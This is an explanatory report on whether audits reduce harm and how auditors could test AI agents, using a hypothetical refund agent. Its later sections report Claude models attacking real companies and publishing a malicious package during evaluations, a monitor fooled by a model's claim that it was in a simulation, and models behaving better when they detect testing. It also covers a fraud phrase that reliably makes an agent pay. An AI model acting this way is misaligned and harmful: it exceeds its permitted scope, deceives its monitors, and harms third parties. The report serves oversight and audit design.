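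None of the four explains the table very well. Scandals and rivals may affect when drafting starts, while laws and large buyers mostly affect whether anybody uses the result. The amount of text that drafters could reuse fits the lags somewhat better. SOC 2 and FedRAMP drew mostly on existing texts, but the AICPA had none to draw on when it wrote its first standards for computers and outsourcing, which were among the three slowest. ISO/IEC 27001 is again the exception, because its committee had its two cloud codes to draw on by 2015 but did not revise the standard for another seven years.

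## Whether audits under new standards reduced harm

A new audit standard can have three effects: auditors test something they used to ignore, companies change their controls, and losses fall. Any of these can happen without the next. Under the AICPA's draft criteria, the shop's auditor might start asking about prompt manipulation, and the shop might respond by writing a policy that its staff never read. Or the shop might install a filter that blocks prompt manipulation, but losses might not fall because fraudsters could switch to sending photographs of somebody else's broken lamp.

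Few researchers have measured whether audits under new standards reduced harm, partly because companies rarely publish their losses. The best study is of factories, and much of the research on software and websites measures other things, such as who applies for a certificate or how investors react to it.

### Websites with a privacy seal

TRUSTe was one of the cheap privacy seals that competed with WebTrust. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined whether shoppers could learn anything from the seal by comparing its membership list with safety ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers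 and checked for spyware.

| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy sites among them | Share | Share among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine (privacy) | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A certificate is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a shopper who saw the seal had reason to be more suspicious. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and domain type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

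TRUSTe, which relied mainly on self-assessment, rarely punished members. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none of them required a member to change anything. It revoked two certificates in ten years.

BBBOnLine was stricter. An applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look safer in the table, but there were only three bad sites and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, members were estimated to be less safe. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones.

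TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Its claim that certification improved sites could be true even if Edelman's figures are right, because TRUSTe might have attracted unusually bad sites and made each of them slightly better. Edelman compared different sites, not the same site before and after certification, so his study shows how useful the seal was to shoppers but not whether certification improved the sites.

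Edelman's measure also differs from TRUSTe's rules. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and an address submitted to it received 485 emails a week. Most people would object to that, but TRUSTe set no limit on the number of emails. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped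 the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants over two years and randomly chose about half of them for these changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
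- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

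The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers also had emissions measured at plants in both groups of the trial. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had records of violations.

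The improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when it found a plant slightly over a limit, but in over 70% when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up mainly when an honest report could shut them down.

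Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody repeated the readings, and rechecks would be weak if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

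The four economists tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by their research network, J-PAL, reports that the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment.

This is hard to apply to technology because a second auditor can remeasure a chimney's emissions, while much of a SOC 2 report concerns procedures. If two auditors disagreed about whether a risk assessment was adequate, they would have no measurement to settle it. An AI agent that issues refunds is closer to the chimney, since a second firm could send it a new batch of fake complaints and count the incorrect payments.

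### ISO/IEC 27001 and the missing incident data

Researchers have found it easier to study how investors react to ISO/IEC 27001 certification than whether it prevents break-ins. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements and found that share prices rose more than normal market movements would explain. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) also examines market reactions to both ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme.

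Neither study measures any of the three effects. Investors may believe that certified companies are safer, or they may expect them to win more contracts. In *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses*, an online experiment with 202 participants, a certificate from an independent body made participants react less negatively to news of a data breach. If real investors behave the same way, a certificate could reduce a company's financial loss from a breach without reducing the harm to customers whose data was stolen.

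The certification company PECB made a more direct claim, that none of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 happened at a certified company. But it also reported that only about 24,000 companies held certificates in 2014. If 2% of companies large enough to suffer a huge breach were certified, and certification had no effect, a list of the 20 largest breaches would still contain no certified company about two times in three.

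The British government has said that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, a measure closer to actual losses. The scheme may well help, since it covers basic measures such as installing updates, but the figure may partly reflect that these organisations were already careful.

Counting incidents could make audits look less effective than they are. A company that installs better monitoring to get certified may detect break-ins it would previously have missed, and so report more of them while suffering fewer. Insurers probably have the data for a better study, which would track claims at companies before and after certification and compare them with claims at similar companies certified a few years later.

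### Card merchants judged after the theft

The payment card industry has long claimed that its standard works because the companies that suffer card theft turn out not to have been following it. Verizon, which investigates many such thefts, wrote in its 2015 report on PCI compliance that none of the companies it had investigated in ten years had been fully compliant at the time of the breach. A Visa executive had said much the same in 2009.

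The American retailer Target is the best-known test of this claim. An assessor found it compliant in September 2013. About two months later, thieves got into Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and by mid-December they had copied about 40 million card numbers from its tills. Target mentioned the assessment in its next annual report and said it expected the card companies' forensic investigator to claim that it had not been compliant at the time of the theft.

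Both judgements could have been sincere. Companies do lapse after passing an assessment, and Verizon's 2015 report found that fewer than a third were still fully compliant less than a year later. Assessors and forensic investigators also search differently. An assessor checks a sample of systems without knowing which ones a thief will use, while an investigator knows how the thief got in and can search the standard's hundreds of detailed requirements for one that fits the breach.

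Suppose 1,000 merchants have passed their assessments, but a thorough investigator could find a lapse at 950 of them. Thieves then rob 20 merchants at random. On average, 19 of the 20 victims would have been non-compliant, even though compliance gave no protection.

Testing whether compliance with PCI DSS helps prevent breaches would require examining unbreached merchants as thoroughly as breached ones. Verizon found that breached companies had complied with less of the standard than other companies it had assessed. This is some evidence that the standard helps, but the two groups had undergone different kinds of examination.

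The card companies also had money at stake. Under Visa's rules, a bank could avoid fines if its merchant had been compliant at the time of a theft, so who paid depended partly on whether the merchant was found non-compliant.

If the investigators are right about the victims, the annual assessment looks worse. A bank that relied on Target's September result would have learned little about Target's security in November, whether the assessor had missed something or Target had since let its security weaken.

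### The allegations against Delve

The Delve case concerns the first effect, whether auditors tested anything at all. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023, and it raised $32 million in July 2025 on the promise that AI could make customers compliant in days.

A former customer writing as DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve*, a long accusation against the company, on 19 March 2026. It says that in December 2025 Delve exposed a spreadsheet with links to customers' confidential audit reports. A few hundred customers then received an email that disclosed the leak and claimed the reports were fraudulent. Several of them shared what they knew and investigated.

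They alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. According to Chio's article in Corporate Compliance Insights, they said the reports shared the same paragraphs, grammatical errors and nonsensical descriptions, with only the company's name and logo changed.

| What DeepDelver alleges | What Delve replies | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before customers had supplied any evidence | It has never signed an audit report, and independent auditors reach their own opinions | Dated drafts and the auditors' working papers |
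| Delve gave customers invented board minutes, risk assessments and security incidents | It provides standard templates | The original text, and whether the meetings took place |
| Audit firms approved reports without checking them | Licensed, independent firms review the evidence | Repeating some of the tests |

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company is an automation platform and does not issue reports. In a later post announcing new support for customers, Delve denies that it fakes evidence. Its founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, say in *Delve Sets the Record Straight on Anonymous Attacks* that every compliance platform uses policy templates. Infinity Compliance (2026) reported that Delve also blamed a targeted cyberattack and the misrepresentation of internal data.

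Delve's denial that it signed any reports does not fully answer the accusation, because the denial could be true even if Delve had written every word for somebody else to sign. The use of templates is a better defense, because many companies use the same cloud services and need similar controls, and auditors often describe routine tests in stock phrases. Templates could explain identical policies and perhaps identical lists of tests, but not an auditor's conclusion that predated the evidence. The dates on the drafts therefore matter more than the 493 reports. Infinity Compliance describes the leaked reports as drafts, which may have changed before anyone signed them.

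DeepDelver, an anonymous customer, says Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a penetration test. The customer's company then adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. It wanted the report quickly and, by this account, got it quickly. The account is believable partly because it embarrasses DeepDelver, and it fits the sceptics' argument about cheap audits. But it is weak evidence on disputed points, because DeepDelver is anonymous and has a grievance.

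The consequences for Delve are better established than the allegations against it. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, gave a breakdown of trust as the reason. Inc. reported that customers including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x had announced they were moving to rivals. The investor and customers may have seen convincing evidence, or may have wanted to distance themselves from a scandal.

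The auditors' role is still disputed. DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient. The consultancy Development Corporate reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certifications. If the allegations are true, hundreds of those companies' own customers accepted reports backed by almost no supporting work. Apparently few noticed, perhaps because a buyer who reads one report can't tell that 492 others are the same.

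### Closer peer review from June 2026

The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, had published its warning about copied reports on 1 February, more than six weeks before DeepDelver's article. In the magazine's piece, Jeff Cook of the audit firm Fortreum said that firms that ignore the standards should be reported to their state board of accountancy. Sean Linton added that accountants can be liable for false claims others make on their behalf, which could include a software vendor's advertising. The AICPA was also considering a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating firms a badge.

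The magazine then published an article in April on the ethical risks of working with such vendors. In May, the AICPA alerted peer reviewers that one engagement file is often not enough to reveal the problem, because a copied report can look sound until a reviewer compares it with another.

A peer reviewer who finds unreasonably short timelines or other warning signs may now select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, led by different partners. The reviewer compares the reports with each other and with the previous year's to look for copied work. If the work falls short, the firm may receive a deficiency in its peer review report and have to change its quality management or let an outsider review its completed engagements. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. In some cases, a specialist also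 checks the reviewer's conclusions. The Journal of Accountancy says only that the board acted on "recent feedback", so it is unclear whether the Delve allegations prompted these changes.

Comparing five reports is a sensible way to catch copying and makes blatant copying riskier, but it is a much weaker check than the one in Gujarat. An accounting firm normally chooses and pays its own peer reviewer, and a review usually happens only every three years. The reviewer also reads the auditor's files instead of retesting the client's systems, so if the five files are different and well written, the reviewer may not discover that the auditor never ran the tests. The colleges in Gujarat caught false readings because they took their own samples from the same chimneys.

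### Assignment, rechecking and penalties

Each of the systems above had some rule against bad audits, but they differed in who chose the auditor, whether anyone repeated the work, and what happened to those who failed.

| System | Who chose the auditor | Who rechecked the work | Penalty in practice | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | The website chose the seal | Almost nobody | Two certificates revoked in ten years | Certified sites were worse than others |
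| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Almost nobody | Severe for the dirtiest plants, if the regulator found out | 29% of readings falsely compliant |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors, and possible closure for the dirtiest plants | About 80% fewer false reports, and less pollution |
| Payment cards | Usually the merchant | Forensic investigators, after a theft | Fines and other costs after a theft | Effect on theft unclear |
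| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company | Accreditation bodies | Possible loss of the certificate | Higher share prices, effect on incidents unknown |
| SOC 2 with closer peer review | The company | A peer reviewer, from files | Mostly corrective action | Too early to tell |

The new system in Gujarat was the only one that combined independent assignment, repeated measurements and a penalty that people had reason to fear, and the only one where researchers showed that harm fell. One successful trial can't prove that all three are necessary. But the old system shows that a threatened penalty achieves little when nobody checks the auditor, because the regulator could close a plant but rarely received an honest reading. Better information wasn't always enough under the new system, since plants slightly over the limit had accurate audits but little reason to change.

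The timing of the penalty also matters. DigiNotar went bankrupt after its breach, and card companies can make a merchant pay after a theft, but by then customers have already been harmed. In Gujarat, an auditor could lose money for one inaccurate set of readings before anyone had traced an illness to the plant.

The AICPA's October draft makes the first of the three effects likely, but it doesn't change who picks the auditor or who repeats the tests. AIUC-1 is somewhat better on rechecking because its tests are quarterly, but AIUC is repeating its own work.

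## What an auditor can test in an AI agent

Rechecking worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney. A second tester can send the refund agent the same complaint, but the agent may answer differently, and that wouldn't prove the first tester wrong. Auditors are used to software that behaves more predictably, which is why they test it less than they test people.

### Why one test can be enough for ordinary software

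A script that refunds every return under $20 needs very little testing. The auditor submits a $15 return and a $25 return, and sees the script refund the first and refuse the second. The script will treat every $15 return the same way until somebody changes it. The same test on a clerk would reveal little about the clerk's other decisions, because clerks get tired, make exceptions and misread forms.

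Auditing standards allow this reasoning. The Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ASA 330*, adapted from the international standard ISA 330, refers to the "inherent consistency of IT processing". An auditor who has seen an automated control work can expect it to keep working unless somebody changes the program or the tables and files it uses.

In the US, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* let the auditor of a listed company carry last year's test forward, a method called benchmarking:

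1. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline.
2. Each year, the auditor tests the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations.
3. The auditor verifies that the control itself hasn't changed, for example from the dates on which the company's programs were compiled.
4. After a while, the auditor tests the control again to set a new baseline.

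Most of the assurance comes from the second and third steps. AUASB's *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) gives the example of an accounting package that accepts an invoice only if it matches a purchase order and a shipping document. The auditor tests this check, then the control that stops people from altering it, and both work. But the company hasn't protected the database of usernames and passwords for the people who are allowed to alter the check. The auditor may then be unable to rely on either test, unless logs show that nobody changed anything.

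A change can also be temporary. The accounting magazine Insight describes a similar control that matches invoices above $50. Someone could raise the threshold to $50,000 for a while, let unmatched invoices through and then restore it. An auditor who tested the control before the change or after the threshold was restored would find nothing wrong.

### What is different about an agent

Part of the refund agent's system is ordinary software. If the payment system enforces the $100 limit, the auditor can attempt a $101 refund, confirm that the system rejects it and check that nobody has changed the setting. If the shop has only written the limit into the agent's instructions, one refusal proves much less, because the agent might approve the next request. The auditor should start by finding out which limits the software enforces regardless of what the model does.

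The model's own decisions can vary from run to run. The AI company Anthropic investigated security incidents involving its Claude models, including one in which a model stopped attacking a company after realising that the company was real. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack. A tester who had seen only the original run would have overestimated the model's caution.

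The model can also change without the shop's knowledge. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code, since changes are then unlikely. Customers can't alter a rented model's code either, but the supplier can change the model on its own servers. Some suppliers let customers stay on a version labeled by date, which helps until the supplier retires that version.

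Under ASA 330, if a company used substantially different controls at different times in the year, the auditor has to consider each separately. If the shop switched models on 1 July, a sample of refunds from before the switch would be poor evidence about refunds after it, so the auditor would need a sample from each half of the year. If the shop changed models every quarter, the auditor could need four samples.

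Even when an edit to an agent is small, an auditor can't easily assume that earlier test results still hold. The AUASB contrasts adding a new report, which probably doesn't affect earlier test results, with changing how a program calculates, which does. An auditor can often tell the two apart by reading the program. It is much harder to read a new sentence in the agent's instructions and tell whether it will affect who gets a refund.

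Finally, fraudsters choose their messages to exploit the agent's weaknesses. Suppose a phrase that ordinary customers almost never use makes the agent pay every time. A random sample of last year's refunds would probably miss it, but a fraudster who discovered the phrase could use it on every order.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising its standard ISA 330. *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB aims to issue the final text in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, 2026). Until then, auditors will have to judge for themselves how much consistency they can expect from a model.

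### What a clean sample of 60 refunds shows

An auditor who can't rely on a single test can check a sample of the agent's decisions, as they would a clerk's. Linford & Co, a firm that performs SOC 2 audits, usually starts with 25 items when it expects no failures in a large population. It extends the sample to 40 after one failure and to 60 after a second. After a third, it concludes that the control doesn't work.

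Suppose the refund agent issued a million refunds last year, and the auditor checks 60 at random and finds them all correct. If a share *p* of the refunds were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 4.9% of the refunds were wrong. The AICPA's sampling guide gives the same figure, as does McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*.

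This is a weak result for a system that handles so many payments. A failure rate of 4.9% would mean about 49,000 wrong refunds, or $4.4 million if each was for $90. The true rate may be far lower, but the sample can't show that.

Rare errors are even harder to find. If one refund in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 0.6% chance (1 − 0.9999⁶⁰) of including at least one wrong refund. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 refunds.

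| Refunds checked, with none wrong | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of catching an error that affects 1 refund in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The auditor chooses at random from a complete list of refunds.
- The list is long. If the agent had issued only 50,000 refunds, five of them wrong, a 95% chance of finding one would take a sample of about 22,500.
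- The auditor recognises a wrong refund on seeing it. If they would miss half of them, for instance because the fake photographs look genuine, the upper limit for 60 clean refunds doubles to nearly 10%.
- The sample covers the same version of the agent as the conclusion.
- For any conclusion about next year, next year's messages must resemble last year's. Fraudsters make this the least safe assumption.

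Linford & Co aims for at least 90% confidence instead of 95%, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate for a given sample but makes it more likely that the true rate is above that limit. At 90% confidence, the AICPA's upper limits are 8.8% for no failures in a sample of 25, 9.4% for one in 40 and 8.7% for two in 60, so the firm applies nearly the same standard at each stage. Because the firm extends the sample after a failure, a control that failed 9% of the time would still pass about one time in six.

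Auditors can improve on a purely random sample. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* notes that a well-designed sample can meet the same objective with fewer items. The shop's auditor might pick more refunds of just under $100, more repeat claimants and more cases from the week after a model change. This should catch more errors, but the simple 4.9% limit would no longer apply to the year's refunds as a whole.

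How much a rare error matters depends on what the agent can do. One wrong refund in 10,000 would cost the shop about $9,000 a year, less than it would cost to look for such errors. If the agent could also delete customer records or change bank details, a single wrong action might cost more than all the wrong refunds combined. Because sampling can miss rare errors, it is less useful for agents that could do more damage.

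### Three kinds of evidence and the opinions they support

Auditors can also examine the controls around the agent, run automated checks on every action it logged, and try to make it misbehave. Each method produces evidence that supports a different audit opinion.

| Evidence | What an opinion could say | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Controls around the agent | The permissions, spending limits, logs and approvals were well designed and worked throughout the year | Whether refunds within the limits were right |
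| Checks of every logged action | In all material respects, the year's refunds followed the stated rules | Anything the rules don't cover or the log doesn't record |
| Adversarial tests | On a given date, a given version met a stated pass mark against a published list of attacks | Other attacks, later versions and different settings |

The first row is close to an ordinary SOC 2 opinion. McGladrey (2026), in *How AI Agents Impact SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, writes that auditors expect a company to trace sensitive actions to an accountable person. A log that names only a shared account doesn't show who approved the action. For a change that an AI system makes to live software, auditors commonly look for a request, an approval, test results and a plan for undoing it. The article appeared on the blog of Teleport, which sells software for these controls. McGladrey argues that defining the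 controls is easier than proving they worked when agents act quickly, particularly if short-lived servers disappear without leaving complete logs.

Automated checks avoid the sampling problem. The AUASB notes that auditors can use software to test an entire population instead of a sample. For the shop, a program could check that every refund matched an order, did not exceed the item's price, stayed within the limit and was paid only once. It would find even a single breach in a million refunds.

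The result is only as reliable as the log. The 2024 amendments to the PCAOB's standards include new wording on auditors' duty to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company provides as evidence (Federal Register, 2024). The shop's auditor could compare the total refunds in the log with the bank statement, which the agent can't edit. A large difference would suggest that the log is missing some refunds.

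A clean log also doesn't prove that the limits work. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors can't infer that a control is effective just because they found no misstatements. A year without a refund above $100 may only mean that nobody asked for one, so the auditor still has to attempt the $101 refund.

Simple rules can't establish whether a lamp was broken. The auditor could have a second AI model read every complaint and flag suspicious ones, but it would make mistakes too. Suppose 100 of the million refunds are wrong, and the second model flags 90 of them along with 1% of the correct ones. Staff would have to read about 10,090 cases to find 90 bad refunds, whereas a random sample of 30,000 cases would contain only about three.

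Adversarial tests are the best of the three for finding the phrase that always works. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness. If 5,000 attacks fail, the auditor can't use the sampling formula to conclude that fewer than 0.06% of real frauds would succeed, because the formula assumes a random sample and fraudsters look for whatever the testers left out. Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

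AIUC-1 sets a quarterly testing schedule. EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* warns that a SOC report describing only an annual penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) may no longer satisfy readers. EY recommends continuous automated checks, periodic tests by skilled people and a targeted test before a significantly changed system goes live. EY sells SOC audits and its article is about software flaws in general, but the last recommendation suits agents well because a test tied to each change is more likely to cover the version in use.

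There is no widely accepted pass mark for how well a refund agent resists attacks, so an auditor today would find it hard to give the opinion in the table's last row. The auditor could more safely report that 12 of 5,000 attacks succeeded against a named version on a named date, and let readers judge. Accountants already do this in agreed-upon procedures engagements, where they report what they did and found without giving an opinion.

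The shop can make some hard questions easier to audit by changing the system. Nobody can prove that a fraudster will never fool the agent. But if the payment system stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $5,000, a successful trick can't cost more than that before a person looks into it. The auditor can test that cap the same way as the $20 script.

### The Claude models that reached real companies

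In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment from its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and describes the first three incidents:

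- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It did this in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library PyPI, from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
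- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic announced the fourth incident in September. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

These tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, so a SOC 2 report on Anthropic's commercial services might not have covered them. The table is written as if the report did cover them.

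| Control | What a SOC 2 auditor would probably have examined | Would the fault have shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | The written design, and the settings of a sample of test environments | Only if the auditor checked an affected environment properly |
| Oversight of the testing partner | The contract, and any assurance report the partner had | Probably not, since neither company knew about the connection |
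| Monitoring | Whether staff had carried out the reviews that Anthropic's procedures required | Perhaps, if the auditor had questioned the limited coverage |
| Tests of the model's behaviour before release | Records that the tests took place and that somebody approved the results | No, because the tests gave no warning |

Anthropic could therefore have received a clean opinion while the connection was open. An auditor who only read the documents would have seen repeated statements that the environment had no internet access. But the fault was in ordinary infrastructure, and anyone who tried to open an outside website from one of the affected machines would have found it.

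Of the rows in the table, monitoring gives an auditor the best chance of finding the gap from paperwork. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards. It also admitted relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. An auditor could have reported that as a design weakness even if staff had followed the procedure perfectly.

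A random sample of 60 test runs would almost certainly have missed the first three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. The chance of including at least one of those six was about one in 390. Raising it to 95% would have required a sample of about 55,000 runs.

Automated checks of the whole log did much better. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. But the review missed a set of records from runs that also had internet access, including those of the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases of similar severity.

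An AI reviewer can also rely too much on an agent's own account. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written claim that it was in a simulation. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. An auditor who uses a model to check an agent's log should therefore have it judge the actions separately from the agent's explanation of them.

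The adversarial tests failed because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. When it built a replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. Even at 30%, ten runs would have a 97% chance of showing the problem at least once, so a few runs of this scenario would have been more useful than thousands without it.

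Anthropic's new rules would be easier to audit. They now require staff and testing partners to verify that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, to state in the prompt what the model may and may not do, and to monitor runs as they happen. An auditor could sample the evaluations, look for a dated record of each check, and repeat some of the connection tests.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, although it has given the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation. The models were also told to attack and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so these incidents don't show how often a refund agent would misbehave. But the shop could make a similar configuration mistake by sending its agent fake complaints while the agent is still connected to the live payment system. The shop's auditor could check the bank statement for payments to the fake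 customers.

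## A dated forecast for agent oversight in audit reports

An auditor could run useful tests on the refund agent today, but few customers will see such tests in a report until the standards or buyers' demands change. One way to estimate when that will happen is to look at how long earlier technologies took. Another is to work forward from the dates in the AICPA's draft. The two methods give quite different answers. The probabilities below are the author's estimates.

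### Where agents stood in late 2026

October 2024, when Salesforce released Agentforce, is probably a better start date for agents than March 2023, when AutoGPT came out, because few companies would have trusted AutoGPT with routine work.

There is no public total of AIUC-1 certificates, but at least six companies held one about a year after AIUC's launch. KPMG announced its own in August 2026 and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders, and Fieldguide also has one. The real number is probably higher, but it could still be below the 40 to 50 seals WebTrust had at its peak. AIUC's consortium has more than 250 members, so the standard has many more known supporters than certificate holders. The gap isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the members are security leaders at large companies, many of which will buy more agents than they sell.

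Outside testing of any kind is rare, or at least rarely public. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by researchers at MIT, Cambridge and other universities, found no information on third-party testing for 23 of them. Most of the developers could point to a general compliance standard such as SOC 2, so a customer who relied on public documents in 2025 would usually have found evidence about the company's security but none about the agent's behaviour.

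### What the past lags imply

The table below adds the median lags of the eight earlier cases to the two start dates for agents. The earlier date in each range is October 2024 plus the shorter median, and the later date is March 2023 plus the longer median.

| Event | Date the past medians imply | What has happened for agents |
|---|---|---|
| First official guidance | April 2030 to September 2033 | The PCI council published its principles in September 2025 |
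| Issued standard | October 2031 to March 2034 | AIUC launched AIUC-1 in July 2025; the AICPA has a draft |
| Compulsory use | April 2033 to September 2034 | The AICPA proposes December 2027 |

Agents are well ahead of these dates. If the AICPA finishes its criteria in 2027, it will have taken three or four years, and only WebTrust was faster. This comparison makes the AICPA look somewhat faster than it is, because its seven AI topics are points of focus rather than requirements like SAS 3.

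The calendar is a better guide than the medians for changes already in the draft, but the medians are more useful for changes nobody has proposed, such as a SOC 2 criterion that names agents. Four of the eight technologies had a standard within six years of the latest start date, which for agents would mean by late 2030. Only two had one within seven years of the earliest start date. That suggests a 25% to 50% chance of such a criterion by late 2030, before considering how the AICPA writes criteria.

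These are loose estimates. Going by the fastest and slowest of the eight cases, a standard for agents would be issued between 2026 and 2048.

### What the calendar implies

The AICPA's proposed date is 31 December 2027, and Umesh reports that the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after it. This matters because the engagement, which is the auditor's work, and the period the report covers can start many months apart.

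If a company hires an auditor in January 2028 to examine its controls during 2027, the engagement starts after the deadline, so the new criteria might apply to a year that is already over. If another company hires its auditor in October 2027 to examine its controls during 2028, the engagement starts before the deadline, so the auditor might be able to use the old criteria for a report that customers receive in 2029.

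The AICPA has worded such dates in several ways:

- The June 2015 draft of the criteria would have applied to periods ending on or after 15 March 2016, according to Schneider Downs' *ASEC Issues Exposure Draft to Revise TSP Section 100, Trust Services Principles*, an accounting firm's summary.
- The September 2016 draft would have applied to reports published after 15 June 2018, according to Schneider Downs' *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Revamped to Align with the COSO 2013 Framework*.
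- The final version of that revision applied to periods ending on or after 16 December 2018, whatever the report's issue date, as Schneider Downs later explained.
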